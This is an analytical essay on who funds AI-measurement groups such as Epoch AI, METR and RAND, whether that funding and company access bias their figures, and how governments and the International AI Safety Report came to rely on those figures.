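Philanthropists pay for much of the work behind these figures, and one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, supports three of the five organisations. Called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One of its main causes is reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, so critics suspect that its grants bias what officials read. Others worry more about the influence of AI companies, which give METR the access it needs and have paid Epoch AI for some of its work.

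### Where the money comes from

| Organisation | Main sources | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving; paid work for companies and governments | $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022 |
| METR | Many donors; a small EU contract | About $17 million through one joint project in 2024; about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 |
| RAND | US government; Open Philanthropy for AI and biosecurity | More than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 |
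| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years from 2019, and more later |
| Stanford AI Index | Stanford HAI; supporting partners, which have included Google and OpenAI | No amounts by partner |

Epoch AI's dependence on one donor, Coefficient, is the easiest to measure. Epoch's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient's nine grants make up about 96% of the total for donations with stated amounts. Nearly half of Coefficient's money came in a single grant in October 2026. The 96% figure somewhat overstates the dependence because it leaves out smaller gifts and paid work. Epoch names the clients for its paid work but not the prices.

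Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU's AI Office and the UK's science ministry. They also include EPRI, the AI Index and METR, so some organisations that officials cite as separate sources have done business with each other. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the boom it measures. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

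METR has more donors and stricter rules on donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for a joint project with RAND on testing AI for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised a much larger sum in 2026. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, describes an earlier, looser rule that excluded only senior decision-makers and kept employees' donations below half of METR's funding.

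METR accepts what it calls "significant" free use of AI companies' models. It names many of its donors but gives few amounts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) summarises its confidentiality policy, under which staff sort information about funding and relationships with AI developers into six levels of secrecy.

RAND receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from US government agencies, so it could survive without Open Philanthropy's money, though its work on AI and biosecurity would probably shrink. Stanford's possible conflict of interest is with the companies it covers, since its AI Index counts models from Google and OpenAI. But Epoch's staff choose which models to count, so Stanford's sponsors have little room to influence the total.

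Epoch or CSET would struggle to replace Coefficient's funding. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the next-largest donor listed, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing that year but expects to give $250 million in 2026. The foundation controls OpenAI, so accepting its grants would raise the same worry as accepting money from the company.

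### RAND, the executive order and the letter to NIST

In October 2023, Politico reported that a network backed by Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers who worked in Congress and federal agencies. In December it reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Executive Order 14110, and that the order's reporting requirements for the most powerful AI systems closely matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. Politico relied on a recording of a RAND staff meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

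In the recording, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told staff that the National Security Council and two government departments were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for several analyses. A spokesman said that RAND gives its research to policymakers and the public on an equal basis.

Both accounts can be true. The government often asks RAND for advice, and a grant can determine which experts RAND has available to respond. Neither account shows that the foundation told RAND what to recommend. Politico's reporting also doesn't explain where the 10^26 FLOP threshold came from, although it makes RAND a more likely source than Epoch's database.

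On 14 December 2023, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four colleagues raised a different objection in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside groups for research. The members complained that NIST had not announced an open competition for the money. They also wrote that AI safety research often cited itself and lacked the quality that comes from responding to expert criticism. They asked NIST to hold it to the standards of other federally funded science.

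The letter didn't name RAND, but Politico reported that RAND was the intended recipient. NIST told reporters that it was considering a competitive process.

The criticism was fair for the work RAND had published by then, since its only report on AI and biological attacks was the interim one. The final report, published six weeks after the letter, addressed much of the complaint about evidence, though it had not gone through journal review. It did not address the complaint about competition for NIST's money, which would have been valid however good RAND's research was.

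### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

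Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that comparing scores on the two sets would show whether OpenAI's access had helped.

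The dispute mattered because OpenAI had announced a score on a test that it had paid for and could see, while readers thought the test was independent. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%, much lower than the score OpenAI had announced in December. The gap doesn't prove that the December score was dishonest. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have used more computation per problem and a different selection of problems.

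Epoch now says it is committed to disclosing all research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Its list still includes OpenAI, which in 2026 commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data and software to check answers to a harder set of unsolved problems. Other donors include Coefficient, which two months after the dispute gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

None of this affects the compute estimates that officials use most. OpenAI did not pay for the model database, and Epoch publishes the reasoning behind many of its entries. But until the disclosure, readers could not tell which of Epoch's products a company had paid for.

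### Do these groups serve regulation or large companies?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to their own advantage. Sacks was attacking Anthropic, not METR or Epoch, but the same charge could easily be made against groups that share Anthropic's donors and publish figures that make AI look powerful. Three months later, the Council of Economic Advisers, in the same White House, used data from Epoch and METR in nine of its fourteen charts.

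Epoch and METR both receive money linked to Anthropic investors. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn later gave Epoch $600,000, and Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidt family's foundation, supports both Epoch and METR. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees doesn't cover investors.

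It is much less clear which figures those investors would want. A long time horizon is good advertising for Anthropic's products, but it also strengthens the case for regulating them. The argument that regulation would help Anthropic depends on the rules burdening smaller rivals more. The 10^26 FLOP thresholds in California and New York do roughly the opposite, because they exempt almost everyone except the largest developers. Nobody can test an accusation of bias unless it specifies which way the figures are skewed, and this one doesn't do so consistently.

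### METR inside Anthropic

METR takes no money from Anthropic but depends on it for access to unreleased models and private data. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

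Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has and that METR has too few staff. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

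The strongest point is about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss its examiners and a bank can't. If free computing and office space count as operational dependence, METR also falls short of Anthropic's own definition of independence, which rules out financial or operational dependence.

But METR's reviews have been critical. In May 2026, METR concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated AI research was low (METR, 2026). METR published both the original review and a revised one, with an appendix on what had changed.

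On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On 5 November, METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

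On the same day, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's influence over what the public could read was greatest here:

| METR's 2026 publication | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| October review | Could veto or redact | Nothing; METR made minor changes after its feedback |
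| November review | Could redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered |
| November assessment | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but only Anthropic can check it in detail. The problem is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

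Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities:

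| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost no speed-up to nearly a threefold one. METR's judgement that the speed-up is "around twice" rests partly on documents readers cannot see, so an official who quotes it is relying more on METR's judgement than on its data.

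METR disclosed other problems with the work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

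METR challenged Anthropic's public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap is public only because METR saw the private version, which is a good argument for access on these terms despite the redactions.

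### Four ways that money could matter

Funders could affect which questions the organisations study, the methods they use, how they word the results, and which officials hear about them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Funders clearly influence which questions get studied. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* places the funder's first big grant to Epoch, $1.96 million, within its work on "potential risks from advanced" AI. Other grants to Epoch had narrower purposes, such as $2.74 million from Coefficient in March 2026 for tracking data centres and two grants from Sentinel Bio for tracking AI models used in biology. Even if the figures are accurate, officials can end up knowing a lot about computing power and little about subjects that nobody paid to measure. A company that gives access rather than money can also remove a question,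 as Anthropic did when it dropped the check on its computing power.

There is little sign that funders have influenced METR's method. Its known errors go in both directions. The mistake it corrected in March 2026 had made the best models look more capable, which might suit donors worried about AI, but leaving out failed human attempts makes time horizons look shorter. A biased organisation would be more likely to make errors that all went in the same direction. Access can still affect the method, since METR had to rely on Anthropic's own index and records.

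Some results go against what the funders or partners might have wanted, which provides a partial test:

| Result | Whose presumed interest it goes against |
|---|---|
| RAND found no significant benefit from AI in planning biological attacks | Open Philanthropy, which wants more work on such risks |
| METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19% | Donors worried about fast progress, and the companies selling the tools |
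| Epoch measured about 10% for o3 on FrontierMath | OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and announced 25% |
| METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, which provides METR's access |

METR did not bury its result either. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) made the slowdown its research highlight.

These results show that the organisations will publish unwelcome findings, but not that they publish all of them. An organisation that suppressed half of its unwelcome results could still produce a similar list. If each organisation publicly registered its studies before starting them, outsiders could count how many were never published. The test also can't show whether funding affects which questions get studied, because it covers only studies that somebody has already agreed to fund.

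The evidence on whether funding affects how these organisations word their findings is mixed. RAND's publicity overstated its null result, but in the direction its AI funder was least likely to want. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) made the evidence that AI speeds up developers sound firmer than it was, which does fit donors' concerns. METR also uses progress reports to raise money, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it asks for about $5 million for each main line of work. But a short report for supporters will naturally leave out caveats, so the firmer wording isn't proof of bias.

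Funding most visibly affects access to officials. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET, several of whose staff moved into government, and for AI work at RAND that put RAND's experts close to the drafting of an executive order. Epoch says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies but prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, "especially in government". Some of its advice to governments on sensitive subjects stays private. METR has responded to requests for comment from several US agencies, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September 2026.

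On 15 September 2026, the House Science Committee met representatives of METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face to discuss AI systems escaping control. Less than three years earlier, the committee's leaders had complained to NIST about unreviewed AI safety research. METR depended on Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, for access. The meeting was still reasonable, because few other groups had seen inside the companies.

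Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including how to fund them. Public money could reduce METR's reliance on free computing from the companies it assesses, but as governments pay for more of this work, they will also choose which questions get asked. The UK's AI Security Institute already funds METR, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help on judging the risk of losing control of AI.

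## Why did governments come to rely on figures from outside?

Officials rarely explain why they chose an outside figure, so their reasons must mostly be inferred from what they used, what they left out and what else was available. Soto and colleagues are an exception and say they wanted "public, often official" indicators that appear quickly. Other plausible reasons are that no official statistics existed, that hours and dollars are easy to understand, that respected intermediaries repeated the figures, and that the producers briefed officials directly.

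### Gaps in official statistics

The Federal Reserve note suggests that governments use outside figures largely to fill gaps in government statistics and company filings. Only two of its eleven charts use data from outside research groups: METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's chip prices. For investment, adoption, productivity and jobs, the Fed's staff found government statistics or company filings.

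The Council of Economic Advisers used outside figures even where official ones existed. The Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks, yet the Council led with McKinsey's 78% adoption figure, which it took from Stanford's AI Index. For investment it used Quid's figures, while Soto and colleagues used government data on data-centre construction and computer equipment. Those government data also include spending unrelated to AI. Analysts can extend the trend from before 2023 and count any spending above it as AI spending, but the Fed's staff warn that this gets less reliable over time.

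Statistical agencies find AI hard to measure, Korinek and McKelvey explain, partly because national accounts sort activity by industry, so spending on AI is spread across data processing, software publishing, professional services and many other headings. Prices are even harder to measure. Statisticians treat a quality-adjusted fall of 20–30% a year as extreme, while Korinek and McKelvey estimate a fall of 94% a year for AI output. To publish such a figure, an agency would have to decide how far test scores reflect economic value, a question METR's and Epoch's critics already argue about.

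The UK had its own measurements of AI capabilities but kept most of them private. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models in November 2023. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It published the report in December 2025, nine months after METR's first time horizons. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the report as the first time the UK had set out such evidence. Other governments and the public therefore had no official series to cite for most of 2025, although British officials had one.

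### Familiar units, free data and quick updates

A time horizon in hours is easier to grasp than a test score, but familiar units can't explain why officials also use Epoch's compute figures, since few people have any feel for FLOP. AISI adopted METR's unit for its own cybersecurity tests because it can draw trends from time horizons, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

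The evidence that free access to data matters is better. Soto and colleagues considered tracking what firms pay for AI but published no series, partly because most pricing is proprietary. The Council used a commercial firm's investment data, but took them from Stanford and Our World in Data, which publish them for free. No official document cites a licence or a ready-made chart as the reason for using particular data, so how much these mattered is a guess.

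Outside producers also published faster than AISI, the official one. AISI estimated a new growth rate for cyber capabilities in February 2026 but published it more than two months later, in a post that also uses a result for Claude Mythos Preview that METR added on 8 May. But quick updates help only if officials use them, and many officials cite a paper that isn't updated.

### The International AI Safety Report

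Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The resulting report is the most official of the intermediaries. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, chairs a team of more than 30 writers, and AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila provide the secretariat.

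Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to adopt. Far more people review the text than would review a journal article, but no editor can reject it. The reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the text assesses.

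Some of the people who make the figures took part too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI is in the writing group, and Nestor Maslej, first author of the 2025 AI Index, is a core writer. The informal reviewers include Jaime Sevilla of Epoch and Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data. Nobody in the writing group is from METR. This overlap brings in people who know the data's weaknesses, but it also means that Epoch's staff helped judge a text that relies heavily on Epoch. The writing group also includes sceptics, such as Sayash Kapoor.

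Four of the five charts in the sections on current and future capabilities use data from Epoch or METR. So do most of the trend claims in the text:

| Claim | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| Scores on four hard tests, 2023–2025 | Epoch |
| Training compute of the largest models grows about 5-fold a year | Epoch |
| Training methods get 2 to 6 times more efficient each year | A 2024 paper by Epoch researchers |
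| The largest training runs cost about $500 million | Epoch |
| The largest run in 2030 will need 4–16 GW | Epoch |
| AI companies' revenue since 2023 | Epoch |
| The length of software tasks doubles every seven months | METR |

The compute projections are inconsistent despite all the reviewers. A summary box says 125-fold growth by 2030 is possible without hitting hard limits, but the text below it says the current trend would lead to about 3,000-fold growth. Growing 5-fold a year gives the first figure after three years and the second after five. Epoch's own study of the limits estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4, would be feasible. Growth of 3,000-fold would need 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, more than Epoch's middle estimate of what chip supply would allow.

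### How the Safety Report words METR's caveats

In the main text, Bengio and colleagues handle METR's result better than the Council did. They give the 80% success rate, say the tasks are well specified, and warn that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. They also report METR's finding of a 19% slowdown among experienced developers.

The opening pages, which more officials will read, are less precise. They state that agents can "reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. The half-hour figure is the 80% horizon, so "reliably" here means that agents fail about one time in five.

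A technical box errs in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues write that success falls "sharply" beyond a model's horizon, from 50% at 2.5 hours to below 25% at four hours. They also put the 80% horizon at 20–30 minutes. On METR's fitted curve, the 50% and 80% horizons together imply a success rate of about 40% at four hours. Raw results on a few long tasks might be lower, but the curve doesn't support so sharp a fall.

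In their footnotes, Bengio and colleagues cite METR's March 2025 paper for both the half-hour horizon and the seven-month doubling time. But the best model in that paper had an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes, so the half hour must come from later data. Like the Council, they combined a recent figure with an older growth rate. Months before the Safety Report's December cut-off for evidence, METR had written in its progress report for June to August 2025 that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend.

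The old rate makes a large difference to the forecast. Bengio and colleagues project tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. AISI calculates METR's recent rate as a doubling every 4.2 months. Starting from half an hour in late 2025, that rate gives about 31 hours by the end of 2027, which is almost four working days and about two years ahead of the projection.

News coverage and governments then pass the claims on. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* attributes the seven-month doubling to "a study" and omits the success rate. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) is a web page, since updated, that introduces the Safety Report and names Australia's representative on the panel. A government that helped choose the reviewers has more reason to trust the result, though no document shows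 an official choosing a METR or Epoch figure because it appeared in the Safety Report. The Council and the Federal Reserve's staff cited METR directly.

### Several citations, one dataset

Our World in Data, which a nonprofit runs with researchers at the University of Oxford, plays a similar role for statistics. It turns other people's data into charts that anyone can reuse, including Epoch's counts of AI models. The Council credited both organisations for its chart of large AI systems by country, so its readers can see the connection. Other documents make the common source harder to spot:

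```
Company statements, papers and news reports
  |
  Epoch AI's model database
    |
    |-- Our World in Data --> Council of Economic Advisers
    |                         (large AI systems by country)
    |
    |-- Stanford AI Index --> South Korea's science ministry
    |                         (third place in notable models)
    |
    |-- International AI Safety Report
        (growth in training compute)
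```

A minister's adviser who collected these documents would have publications from the White House, the South Korean government and an international panel, with Oxford and Stanford also named. But all of them copied their figures from Epoch, so their agreement would show only that they had copied correctly, and they could all be wrong if Epoch had missed a group of Chinese models.

The OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030 add to the apparent agreement. Bengio and colleagues include them in the Safety Report as the work of a separate international body, but their summary of the scenarios cites the same METR and Epoch studies as the surrounding text.

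Korinek and McKelvey go further and treat agreement between data sources as evidence. Their main estimate of American spending on AI computing combines a commercial firm's electricity projections with two Epoch datasets, one on the power use and speed of each chip and one on the mix of chips in use. They check the result against a third Epoch dataset, on chip sales, and call the two sets of data "largely independent". That description is partly fair, because the electricity projections don't come from Epoch and the chip-sales figures don't depend on finding individual clusters.

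The agreement is weaker than it sounds. American spending rises from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or 5.9-fold, while world spending in the check rises 10.4-fold. The difference in geographic coverage alone can't easily explain the gap. If the United States had 75% of the world total in 2025, as Epoch's cluster data suggest, its 2023 spending would have been 1.3 times the world's (0.75 × 10.4 / 5.9), which is impossible. Even a 50% share in 2025 would mean that the American share had fallen from 88% in two years. At least one of the figures must be well off, and the check is poorly suited to identifying which because it shares a supplier with the main estimate.

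### Briefings and press coverage

METR told officials about its work early. Its *AI action plan comment*, submitted to the White House in March 2025, describes "forthcoming research" on the length of tasks that AI can do. But it was one of thousands of public comments, and the Council's paper ten months later cites METR's blog post. No public record shows whether the submission had any effect.

METR wrote in November 2025 that its research would feed into "government risk tracking", but this doesn't show that officials used the results. Its report on the previous summer lists thirteen news outlets that had covered its work, from Reuters to The Economist, and no meetings with officials. Press coverage is therefore at least as plausible a route to officials as private briefings. The best evidence of direct contact is that RAND's president told staff the National Security Council had asked for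 analyses.

### What governments measure themselves

AISI's cyber time horizons are the closest official equivalent to METR's series. Its staff give each task a human time, which they measured for over a third of the tasks and took from expert estimates for the rest. They use an 80% success rate, and they recalculated METR's trend at the same rate over a similar period:

| | AISI | METR, recalculated by AISI |
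|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding and exploiting security weaknesses | Mostly software engineering |
| Doubling time since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 4.2 months |
| Growth in a year | 5.9-fold | 7.2-fold |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 6 | 31 |
| Text a model may process | 2.5 million tokens per task | Large enough not to hold the model back |

AISI's agreement with METR is much better confirmation than the agreement between documents that share Epoch's data, because AISI ran its own tests on its own tasks. When any single model is left out, AISI's estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes METR's 4.2. Both bodies assume that human working time is a good measure of task difficulty, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

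The closeness of the two rates also depends on how AISI calculated METR's. AISI wanted to compare them at the same success rate and from a similar starting point. METR's own estimate for models since 2024, at 50% success, was a doubling every 89 days, or 2.9 months. An official who compared that published figure with AISI's 4.7 months would see a large disagreement.

AISI's series has been no more stable than METR's. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every eight months, and three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI's tests reached their limit at about the same time as METR's. AISI keeps the token cap because without it the models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. The cap makes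 models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do.

Government and outside testers also share tools. METR's version 1.1 runs on Inspect, testing software that AISI developed. METR has released its own platform for large-scale tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, has published assessments of particular models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's. None of the Council's fourteen charts or the Federal Reserve's eleven uses its results. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, buys expertise from METR and Epoch.
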